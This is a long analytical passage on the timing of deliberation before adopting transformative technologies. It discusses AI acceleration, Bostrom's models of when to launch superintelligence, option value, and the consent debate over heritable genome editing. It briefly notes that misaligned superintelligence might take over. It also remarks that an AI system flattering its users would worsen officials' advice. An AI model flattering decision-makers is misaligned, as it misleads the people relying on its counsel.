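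The formula applies when the steps happen one after another and none is skipped. A society could instead run some steps at the same time or start earlier. It could also shorten the hearings, but then it would deliberate less.

The answer depends heavily on why the remaining tenth or fifth is slow. Some delays come only from scheduling, which people can change. In Ogburn's day, for example, some legislatures met only every second year. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin wondered whether Congress could sit around the clock, in shifts. MacAskill thought this might add working hours, but not nearly enough, and both men doubted that politicians would agree to it in time. Other delays are part of what makes deliberation valuable. Before changing her mind about a serious matter, a person often has to hear an objection and find a week later that it still bothers her.

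### Which decisions can wait for AI advice

Some people conclude that societies should put off most of these decisions until AI is good enough to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the argument in terms of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. If a superintelligence is aligned, which roughly means that it acts as its designers or users intend, people can use it to solve their other problems. If it is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other problems will no longer matter. On this view, people today should therefore work on alignment rather than on the other problems.

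The two authors accept this for some questions. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, because the early work only matters until the AI arrives. They also see little point in doing much now to prepare for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they want a few people to become experts in it. But they give four reasons why other decisions cannot wait.

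- **Early challenges.** Some problems may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Better AI would be no remedy later, because the same group would control it.
- **Closing windows.** States are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the paper expects major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so today's rules may still apply when much better advice is available.
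- **Time lags.** Treaties take years to negotiate and officials serve terms of several years. The people in charge will also rely on what they learned long before, and no adviser can give them ten years of background in an afternoon.
- **The veil of ignorance.** Philosophers use this phrase for choosing rules without knowing what position one will hold under them. The United States and China might both agree today that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, because each would rather be sure of 20 percent of the world's resources than have a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign.

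The argument about closing windows and time lags seems the most secure because it relies on ordinary facts about treaties and careers. The veil of ignorance is a good reason to negotiate early, but it is a weaker reason to think an early agreement would hold. Whoever wins would have little reason to keep a deal they would no longer sign, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

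A decision can also move from one group to the other if people postpone the problem itself. The paper's example is an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for the time being. People could then wait for better advice about how to govern space, but they would have to reach the agreement without that advice.

Good advice doesn't help officials who can't get it or won't take it. MacAskill expects companies to adopt AI quickly and governments to be slower, because of data privacy and purchasing rules and because people may not accept machines exercising political power. The paper notes that politicians could already get better advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology. An AI system that flattered its users would make this worse.

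In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race between countries to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Supporters of such a race argue that going slower would gain little, because more capable AI would help researchers make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many of the dangers also need social responses, such as an agreement between rival powers or a law that keeps AI away from people who would misuse it. Many social processes, they write, "are slow and cannot be sped up arbitrarily". Passing a law takes time, especially in a democracy, and so does the public discussion that ought to come before it.

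They concede that language models can already improve political deliberation, as an experiment with AI mediation found. Their claim therefore allows for a large gain in speed, as long as the gain has a limit, but they don't estimate that limit. Their point about secrecy doesn't depend on the estimate. Developers in a race hide their work from competitors and therefore from the public, who then can't deliberate about it, however fast they think.

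They also point out that racing leaves less time to learn at each stage. If development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI systems before the next one replaces it. The same would apply to regulators who hoped to learn about one generation before having to judge the next.

### Whether technology will accelerate this much

This matters most if technology does speed up severalfold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely. They say human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total cognitive effort grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow far more quickly, and technology would advance faster as a result. They consider such an "intelligence explosion" more likely than not this century and say it may well begin within a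 decade. They also accept that progress could stall, leaving AI about as important as the personal computer or the internet.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI will greatly speed up technological change. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, do not share many of his views. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, though they note that AI might offset this by finding more efficient algorithms. Even if an AI invented hundreds of new drugs, they would still need human trials and official approval. AI could therefore improve very quickly while the technology that reaches hospitals and farms changed much more slowly.

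In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the disagreement is largely about history. People who expect AI to transform society tend to assume that technological progress follows a long-run pattern, and technical knowledge of today's AI cannot settle whether it does. The paper cites the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams was wrong, but he reasoned from coal, so his failure is weak evidence against an argument based on machines that do research. Fisher and Severini also find that sceptics rely on philosophical assumptions of their own, so the paper is more useful for lowering confidence on both sides than for choosing between them.

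A smaller acceleration would be much easier to handle. In the 50-week example, people could keep up with technology moving three times as fast if AI did the expert work six times as fast. That would be demanding, but a threefold acceleration is below the ceiling of five, while a tenfold acceleration is well above it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare before knowing which of these will happen, because anyone who waits for certainty will begin too late. They compare this to insuring a house before there is smoke in the kitchen. The comparison works well for measures with little downside, such as training officials to use AI or agreeing in advance on a signal that the acceleration has begun. The signal they suggest is the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. The comparison works less well for their proposal to slow the acceleration, because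 that would also postpone medical treatments and other benefits.

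## What delay costs and when more deliberation stops paying

While people deliberate about a technology, they go without its benefits. If a gene drive would prevent a tenth of the world's malaria deaths, each year that debate delays its release means about 61,000 more deaths. The debate may still be justified, because nobody could undo a mistaken release. Economists developed a test for such cases in the 1970s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has recently applied similar reasoning to superintelligence.

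### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry identified a fault in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the fault using a forest that a country can keep or clear for farming. The usual method compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever. It leaves out the choice of keeping the forest for now, learning what its plants and animals are worth, and then deciding. A country that has already cleared the forest can't use what it learns. Economists call the value of learning during the wait "quasi-option value", the part of option value that matters most here.

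Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing. A society can irreversibly commit to it now, or wait one period and learn which payoff it would bring.

- **Going ahead now** is worth half of 4, minus the cost of 1, which makes 1.
- **Waiting** is worth 3 if the news is good, because the society then pays 1 and receives 4. If the news is bad, it does nothing and loses nothing. The average is 1.5.

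Later benefits usually count for less. If next period's benefits count for 90 percent of today's, waiting is worth 1.35, compared with 1 for going ahead now. If they count for only 60 percent, waiting is worth 0.9, and the society should go ahead now even though it would learn everything by waiting one more period. The two choices are equally good when next period's benefits count for two-thirds of today's.

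Now suppose the bad outcome pays 1.5 instead of nothing. That is more than the project costs, so the society would go ahead whatever it learned by waiting, and waiting would only delay the project. Going ahead now is worth 1.75, while waiting is worth 90 percent of that, or about 1.58.

Waiting is worthwhile only if people will learn something that could change their choice, and only if the benefit of learning it outweighs what they lose in the meantime. A government that commissions a five-year study of a technology it has already decided to adopt gets no option value from the study.

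Few estimates exist of how large this value is in practice. A study of Costa Rican forests, described by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than basic questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued being able to decide a year later at more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average for cleaner water. These results are too far apart to assume that the value of waiting is large just because a decision is irreversible.

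Waiting can do irreversible harm too. A country that delays cutting its emissions avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. The calculation of whether to wait has to include both losses.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that most discussions of superintelligence consider the losses it might cause but not the losses from delaying it. Critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk of death. Bostrom instead compares it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who will probably die within months without it. The operation might kill him today, but if it works he gains many years.

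He says humanity resembles the patient because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a "person-affecting view") and asks when launching superintelligence would lengthen their lives.

His simplest model offers two choices, launching now or never. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

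x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀).

Here x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. The yearly death rate is m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If the death rate never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate.

Bostrom takes 40 years as the average time people have left, roughly life expectancy at birth minus the median age of the world's population. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the condition becomes x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would accept any risk below that.

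This result depends mostly on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three, or two in three if life also became twice as good. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but it is not evidence that superintelligence would deliver any of these lifespans.

### How long to wait

Few people think the choice is between now and never. A patient might put off an operation until surgeons get better at it, and safety research might likewise make superintelligence less dangerous. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. The delay that gives living people the most expected years is

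t = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ], where r = −ln(1 − g).

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With his death rates, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
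| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the delays are short. Only a very high initial risk, combined with slow progress, justifies waiting for decades.

Bostrom then varies his assumptions and reports that the basic pattern holds. That seems right when safety improves at a reasonable pace. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3 percent a year, valuing later years slightly less simply because they are later. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good.

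The discount rate and the quality of later life matter far more when safety improves slowly. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, applying the discount rate changes the best delay from none to 29 years, and assuming that life also becomes twice as good changes it back to none. In a case like this, the answer depends on a value judgement about how much people should care about later years, which experts on AI cannot settle.

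Bostrom also allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Including this reluctance makes the delays somewhat longer.

### A simplified stopping rule

A simplified version, cruder than any of Bostrom's models, makes it easier to see why the delays come out as they do. Suppose that life after a successful launch is so long that all a person cares about is reaching it. Let m be the yearly death rate, P₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and k the rate at which that risk falls. If the launch happens after t years, the person's chance of reaching the good outcome is

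exp(−m·t) · (1 − P₀ · exp(−k·t)).

The first factor is the chance of living until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment to launch, which comes when the risk has fallen to

m / (m + k).

At a risk of P, waiting one more year raises the chance of success by about k·P but lowers it by about m·(1 − P), because the person may die first. The two effects are equal at the threshold.

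This example assumes a starting risk of 50 percent and m = 0.025, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. If k = 0.1, the first year of waiting gains about 5 percentage points and loses about 1.25, so waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk has fallen to 20 percent and another year would gain 2 points and lose 2, so the wait should end. If k = 0.5, the wait should end after about 4.7 years, when the risk is just under 5 percent. If k = 0.01, the first year gains only half a point and loses 1.25, so there is no reason to wait.

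Very fast and very slow learning both favour going early. If people learn fast, they soon finish the useful part of the work, and if they learn slowly, waiting adds deaths faster than it lowers the risk. The optimal delay is longest at an intermediate learning rate, k, of about 0.08, where it is still only a little over nine years.

Launching early in the slow case still leaves the person with a 50 percent chance of death, and waiting would not have helped much. Raising k would help far more, so how people use a delay can matter more than how long it lasts. The person's best chance of reaching the good outcome is 50 percent at k = 0.01, 64 percent at k = 0.1 and 85 percent at k = 0.5.

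The formula is also a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for ending deliberation. A rule based on a level of risk has an advantage over one based on a number of years. Bostrom points out that people who set a launch date may postpone it when it arrives, and do so again at every new date. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may also have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. A rule such as "launch when the risk is below 20 percent" has no date to postpone, but it works only if people can measure the risk.

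In one of Bostrom's later models, nobody knows how risky a system is at the start. The initial risk could be 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a further fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of the time. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Even so, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. A fixed delay does worse because it ignores the test results. Bostrom adds that tests are of little use unless the people in charge let the results change their decision.

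### When to pause, and how a pause can go wrong

Bostrom thinks safety progress will come in bursts, so the risk won't fall at the steady rate assumed so far. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for faults and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then slower gains once they have solved the easier problems.

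If a burst of safety progress follows the arrival of AGI, a month of waiting reduces the risk most just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up development and then pause for a few months to a few years. The case for this plan depends heavily on the burst of progress, which is a reasonable guess about systems nobody has yet studied. The plan also requires developers to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping.

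He also warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it achieved nothing and refuse to pause again when it would help. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules, or into military programmes exempted on national-security grounds. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains new systems, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. Enforcing a pause might require a dangerous amount of state power, and a temporary measure might become permanent.

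Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these dangers, so no one can tell from his list whether a particular pause is a good idea. The pause in recombinant DNA research avoided most of the dangers, but no army was competing for the biologists' results. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause by a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra safety work, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

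### When future generations count

All these results change if people who do not yet exist also count. Bostrom made the best-known case for counting them, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). In a note to the new paper, he says the earlier one shows how even very long delays could in theory be best if they lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

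The reason is the length of the future at stake. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Waiting ten million years would use up 1 percent of that time, so it would be worth doing if it cut the risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Everyone alive today would be long dead, but on this view the people who came later would matter just as much.

In the simplified formula, m then becomes the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity before the launch. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this chance is 0.1 percent and the starting risk is 50 percent. The best delay then grows from about nine years to about 39 with k = 0.1, and from zero to about 170 years with k = 0.01. Waiting does much less harm in this calculation because a person's death no longer ends the future being valued.

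Greater danger from other threats also shortens the delay. If those threats had a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the delay would fall from 39 years to about 17. Bostrom expects such dangers to grow as other technologies become more powerful. Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future therefore has a reason not to wait indefinitely.

The two papers are compatible because each works out what a different moral assumption implies. But for the same technology and the same evidence, one assumption implies going ahead today and the other implies waiting longer than anyone now alive will live. A society must therefore decide whose interests count before it can work out how long to deliberate, and that decision also needs deliberation.

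### Adopting a technology gradually

Bostrom models the launch as a single event, although he notes that it might happen in many small steps. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that different parts of the economy can adopt at different times while society learns how dangerous it is. They find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. Early adopters gain some of the benefits while the rest of the economy stays out of danger. As time passes without serious harm, people have more reason to think the technology is safe and can extend it faster.

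Their most surprising result is that when a technology's possible harm is large and grows with its productivity, faster improvement makes slower adoption the better choice. Society gives up more benefits by delaying a more powerful technology, but that technology can also do more damage, which makes it more important to learn about the danger before relying on it, so a bigger promised benefit is not by itself a reason to hurry.

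In this model, unregulated companies tend to adopt the technology too fast because they keep the profits while others suffer part of the harm. A single rule for the whole economy helps but generally does not fix the problem, because the harm the same AI system could do may differ greatly between, for example, a hospital and a film studio.

These conclusions assume that society learns about the harm over time, even without using the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the conclusions can reverse if people learn by using it. Waiting then teaches them little, while wider use reveals problems sooner. This favours faster adoption, particularly if people can withdraw the technology afterwards.

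Both models can be right about different technologies. A chatbot that gives poor legal advice will draw complaints within weeks, and its maker can change it or take it down. Its faults may never show up in a laboratory, so a long delay before release would waste time. That reasoning fails for a gene drive that nobody could recall. Before deciding to wait, people should ask whether they expect to learn what they need from laboratory testing or only from use.

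### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's paper for considering only people who exist now and, for the most part, only their well-being. Many people care about what happens after they die. They want their grandchildren to have children, or simply do not want humanity to die out. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a thousand-year life. He cites no survey, and answers would probably vary with age and health, but it is hard to believe that many would accept a 95 percent risk.

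Bostrom expects concern for others to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. That works when everyone involved is alive today. But if someone wants a later launch for the sake of people born in 2150, no opposing preference offsets theirs, because those future people can't ask for an earlier launch for the sake of people alive today.

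Bostrom has told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he studied it because it may be one part of a more complex position. He writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom make a striking case for speed and then disown it when challenged. It is normal for a philosopher to work out what one moral view implies. Still, Bostrom writes in the abstract that high risks are "often worth accepting", and a minister who read only the abstract could easily miss how much that conclusion depends on the person-affecting view.

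A deeper difficulty is how the model treats extinction. Bostrom notes that the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple condition is therefore met equally by a 96 percent chance that everyone dies and by a plan that certainly kills 96 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second plan monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who values humanity's survival should find the 96 percent chance of extinction even worse. Bostrom answers that the condition shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out, though none of them counts the loss of future generations.

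Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. A surgeon operates on patients who have agreed to the risk, and others can refuse, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who object. Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation cannot answer this objection, because an operation can be in a patient's interest without the patient having agreed to it.

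Bostrom discusses at length how the best launch date differs from person to person, so critics who say he ignores distribution are only partly right. In the simplified formula, with a starting risk of 50 percent and k = 0.1, someone with ten years left to live should want the launch now, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about twelve and a half years. He adds that if policy gives extra weight to people who are worse off, it should favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

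A person who thinks that around 70 years make a full life would disagree, because a failed launch would deprive the young of the years that matter most. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth having today because illness and loneliness so often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives even when ill, but not of how much risk they would impose on the young to live longer.

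The paper is weaker on who would receive the benefits. In its models, everyone who survives gets the same long life. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country, or the people who build the system, might gain more, but he leaves such questions aside. If only a rich minority received the new medicine, everyone else would face the same danger for a much smaller reward.

Bostrom's treatment of life extension without superintelligence also needs more work. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI slowed ageing first, people could wait much more safely. In the simplified example, cutting the death rate to a tenth lengthens the best delay from nine years to about 30. He recognises this and models cases where the death rate falls sharply before launch. In his own example, people who expect a 90 percent drop in age-related decline within five years might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence.

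But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is or builds that chance into his main results. He thinks large reductions in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, partly because new treatments need long clinical trials. A superintelligence's treatments might need trials too. If they took 20 years to reach people, his 97 percent threshold would fall only to about 95 percent. The missing estimate matters more than this lag, because a fair chance of longer lives without superintelligence is a reason to fund medical research and wait to see whether it works.

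### Waiting for moral knowledge

In these models, people wait so that engineers can make a system safer. People might also wait to find out whether they should want the technology. A society considering a gene drive, for example, may know exactly how the drive works and still be unsure whether people have the right to wipe out a wild population of animals.

Traeger's example can represent this uncertainty if the payoffs of 4 and nothing stand for the project's value under the moral view people would reach after thinking hard. Unlike in the original example, though, nobody can promise an answer by next year. Suppose there is some chance that a year of reflection settles the question, and that otherwise the society goes ahead knowing no more than before. If benefits a year from now count for 90 percent as much as benefits today, waiting is better only if that chance is above about 22 percent.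 Philosophers have argued about the moral standing of animals for centuries, so 22 percent in any one year looks high. It may be more realistic for a narrower question that few people have studied, such as who should be able to veto a release that crosses a border.

It is also harder to know when to stop deliberating about a moral question than when to stop testing a system. Engineers can measure whether a system fails less often, but no one can measure whether a society makes fewer moral errors. Those errors could even increase during deliberation if people grow used to a practice or propaganda misleads them. Agreement is not a reliable sign that a society has deliberated enough, because people can agree on a mistake.

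Moral learning may also change which effects of delay count as losses. To produce a date, Bostrom's calculation needs values for years of life, quality of life and the people it includes. If reflection might change those values, using today's values to decide how long to reflect assumes part of the answer. People can reduce this problem by running the calculation under several moral views and looking for steps that do well under all of them. Faster safety research is one such step, because it lowers the risk whether or not the calculation includes future generations.

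Moral learning has an advantage over safety research because it can continue after a launch, as long as people survive and keep the power to change course. A society that permits a new medical technique and later judges it wrong can stop using it, though it can't undo the effects on patients already treated. Waiting for moral knowledge is therefore most valuable before a decision that would fix one set of values in place or destroy something unique.

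## Whose agreement is needed before going ahead

People give at least five answers to who must agree to a consequential decision, each based on a different principle. Häggström would allow a superintelligence launch only with the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In 1974, Berg's committee appealed only to other scientists. Two years later, the Cambridge city council claimed a say because Harvard's laboratory was in its city.

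Some people think experts should make the decision because they understand the dangers best. Experts can answer factual questions, such as whether a drug damages the liver. Their knowledge is less useful for deciding whether people should want the drug at all, and they often have careers or money at stake.

Others would leave the decision to elected governments, because voters can remove them and their laws bind everyone in the country. But people abroad can't vote a government out, even if a gene drive it approves spreads across the border.

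A wider principle is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* gives a democratic version, in which society as a whole should decide, not just experts, institutions or markets. When effects cross borders, the same principle suggests that all nations should agree. Because states are legally equal, each has a claim to be asked, but each can also ignore the others.

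Future people would live with the effects longest but cannot agree to anything. Someone alive today, perhaps an ombudsman or a trustee, would have to speak for them, on the principle that the interests of absent people count too. Two such representatives could easily disagree, and they could not consult the people they represent. One might support a technology because it would spare children an inherited disease, while the other might oppose it because children would have to live with the results of an experiment.

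Heritable genome editing is a good test of these answers, because nearly three years before anyone announced the birth of a gene-edited baby, scientists had written that going ahead should require public agreement.

### The two conditions of 2015

Genome editing means changing a chosen stretch of DNA, today mostly with a tool called CRISPR. Editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient. But if doctors edit an embryo and a child grows from it, nearly every cell may carry the change, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit it.

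In 2015 researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported that they had edited human embryos, choosing ones that could not develop into babies. The Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis recalls in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) that this report prompted the US, British and Chinese academies to hold an international summit in Washington that December. Its twelve organisers included Baylis and Paul Berg, whose 1974 letter had paused recombinant DNA research.

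In their closing statement, National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers called it "irresponsible" to use heritable editing in patients unless and until two conditions held:

1. Researchers have resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues, with an appropriate understanding and balancing of risks, potential benefits and alternatives.
2. There is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

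They also wanted regulators to oversee any use. They judged that no proposed use met these criteria, because researchers had not explored safety adequately, few cases offered a compelling benefit, and many countries banned the practice. The bans were their only evidence about public agreement. This evidence is weak because bans show what legislators decided, in some countries long before CRISPR existed, not what people would think after hearing the arguments.

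The organisers said they sought such wide agreement because genetic changes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay in one country. They wrote that each nation has the authority to regulate what happens on its territory, but that all nations share the human genome. They did not specify whether "society" meant a nation or the whole world, how anyone would measure its agreement, or who would declare that it had been reached. They did ask the academies to set up a permanent forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and the general public.

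Hardly anyone else set the bar so high. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, tabulated 61 statements on heritable editing from the preceding three years. By her table, 48 encouraged public input, but only five, including the summit's, encouraged societal consensus. (A 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligence sets a similar pair of conditions, broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".)

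### The 2017 report

In February 2017 a committee of the US academies concluded that regulators should permit clinical trials of heritable editing for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Caution, in the words of the academies' announcement, *With stringent oversight heritable human genome editing could be allowed*, "does not mean prohibition". The committee dropped societal consensus and set ten criteria of its own, which Brokowski lists:

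- There is no reasonable alternative.
- The aim is to prevent a serious disease or condition.
- Researchers edit only genes that cause the disease or predispose people to it.
- They change those genes only into versions associated with ordinary health.
- Credible data on the health risks exist.
- Institutions monitor the participants' health during the trial.
- They have plans to follow up over the long term.
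- They combine transparency with protection of privacy.
- Someone keeps the risks to society under control.
- Safeguards prevent the technique from spreading to other uses.

None of these criteria requires anyone outside the process to agree. Baylis called the report an about-face because, on her reading, the committee no longer asked the public whether to allow heritable editing, only whether to extend it from preventing disease to enhancing healthy people. She suspects that scientific prestige and a lucrative market were among the motives, but she has no direct evidence. The committee may simply have preferred criteria that a regulator can check, such as whether a follow-up plan exists, since nobody had worked out how to detect a consensus. But not all ten criteria are so concrete. Brokowski asks what it would mean to control societal risks, and who would be responsible if the controls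 failed.

### Which consensus He Jiankui broke

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Critics around the world accused him of violating an international consensus. In *Human Genome Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), Baylis identified three consensuses they might have meant.

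A political consensus against heritable genome editing did exist, and He Jiankui broke it. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids heritable changes to the human genome, and it bound the 29 countries that had ratified it. In a 2014 survey of 39 countries, 25 banned heritable editing by law and four more by guidelines.

A scientific consensus is harder to find. Some scientists wanted a moratorium, while others wanted a route to clinical use. British scientists had already persuaded Parliament to permit mitochondrial donation, which can also make a heritable change. It replaces faulty DNA in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. But He Jiankui failed even the tests of scientists who were open to heritable editing, because he had worked in secret and without a good medical reason.

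The societal consensus that the summit required did not exist in 2018, so He Jiankui broke its condition by going ahead. Campaign groups made this point in their *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018), adding that the condition had been meant to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves.

The organisers of the summit that He disrupted did not repeat this condition in their statement, although many critics cited it against him. They wrote that the risks were still too great for trials, but it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. A few weeks later the presidents of the US and Chinese academies called for broad scientific consensus instead. They wanted society to join in agreeing on how to proceed, which left aside whether to proceed at all.

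### A moratorium with an end date

Eric Lander, one of the 2015 organisers, and colleagues tried to restore it. Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called on 13 March 2019 for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable editing, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Genome editing in humans* (2019). Governments would voluntarily pledge to allow no such use for a fixed period, and the group suggested five years. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody transferred an edited embryo to a woman's uterus.

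After that period, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, justified the use openly and established broad societal consensus in favour. The group suggested two years for this discussion. The Conversation's *Experts call for halt to CRISPR editing* makes clear that the consensus would be within the nation.

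This improved on the 2015 condition by settling whose society had to agree and by reserving time for discussion before any decision. If governments had adopted the ban at once, it would have lasted until March 2024, and a country that then gave notice could have decided by March 2026.

The Center for Genetics and Society, which wants a binding prohibition, collected reactions to the proposed moratorium. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan said that governments would need to impose substantial penalties and pay for public deliberation. Hille Haker of Loyola University objected that the outcome of a moratorium should not be assumed in advance. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University welcomed the proposal on the condition that people used the time. He said that societies had invested hugely in the science and far too little in ways for people in many countries to deliberate about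 it. His point applies to any pause, because a five-year delay does not help societies deliberate unless someone organises the discussion.

### What Baylis means by consensus

Baylis argues that nobody may go ahead without consensus. She writes that the human genome, "metaphorically speaking, belongs to all of us", so everyone should have a say in whether to change it. She adds that the state of the science in 2017 gave no reason to hurry. She also makes a practical argument, taken from the World Economic Forum, that rules are more stable when the people they affect have helped to think them through.

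The consensus she has in mind requires more than a majority vote but less than unanimity. Suppose 80 percent of a country's voters would let parents edit out inherited deafness, but most deaf voters are among the 20 percent against. A referendum would pass easily, but someone looking for consensus would still have to ask why the people who know deafness best object, and whether anyone had answered their objections.

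Baylis takes her models from communities that decide by consensus. The philosopher John Beatty describes "no-objection" and "let-stand" decisions, in which people may let a decision stand without agreeing with it. In his examples, the Navajo discuss an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think it worth pressing their view, and Quakers look for the direction in which the group as a whole feels called. Baylis adds a women's peace camp, whose members said they had reached consensus when no woman felt that her position had been misunderstood or denied a proper hearing.

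A determined opponent can hold up a decision indefinitely under the Navajo rule, but under the peace camp's rule only until they have had a proper hearing. Baylis does not choose between these models, and she admits that she cannot fully explain how people would recognise a broad societal consensus. This is a serious gap in a threshold, because somebody has to be able to tell when society has crossed it.

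### Whether consensus is attainable

Alta Charo, who co-chaired the 2017 committee, thinks a global consensus "is simply impossible", and asks whether anyone would calculate it by majority, poll or vote. Baylis replies that an international consensus can hardly be impossible when so many people accused He Jiankui of breaking one. This reply is weak, because people can agree that a secret and medically needless experiment was wrong and still disagree about every use anyone might seriously propose.

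A better reply is that the 2015 wording requires consensus only on "the proposed application". That could be preventing one fatal childhood disease in families with no other way to have a healthy child of their own, and people are much more likely to agree on that than on designer babies.

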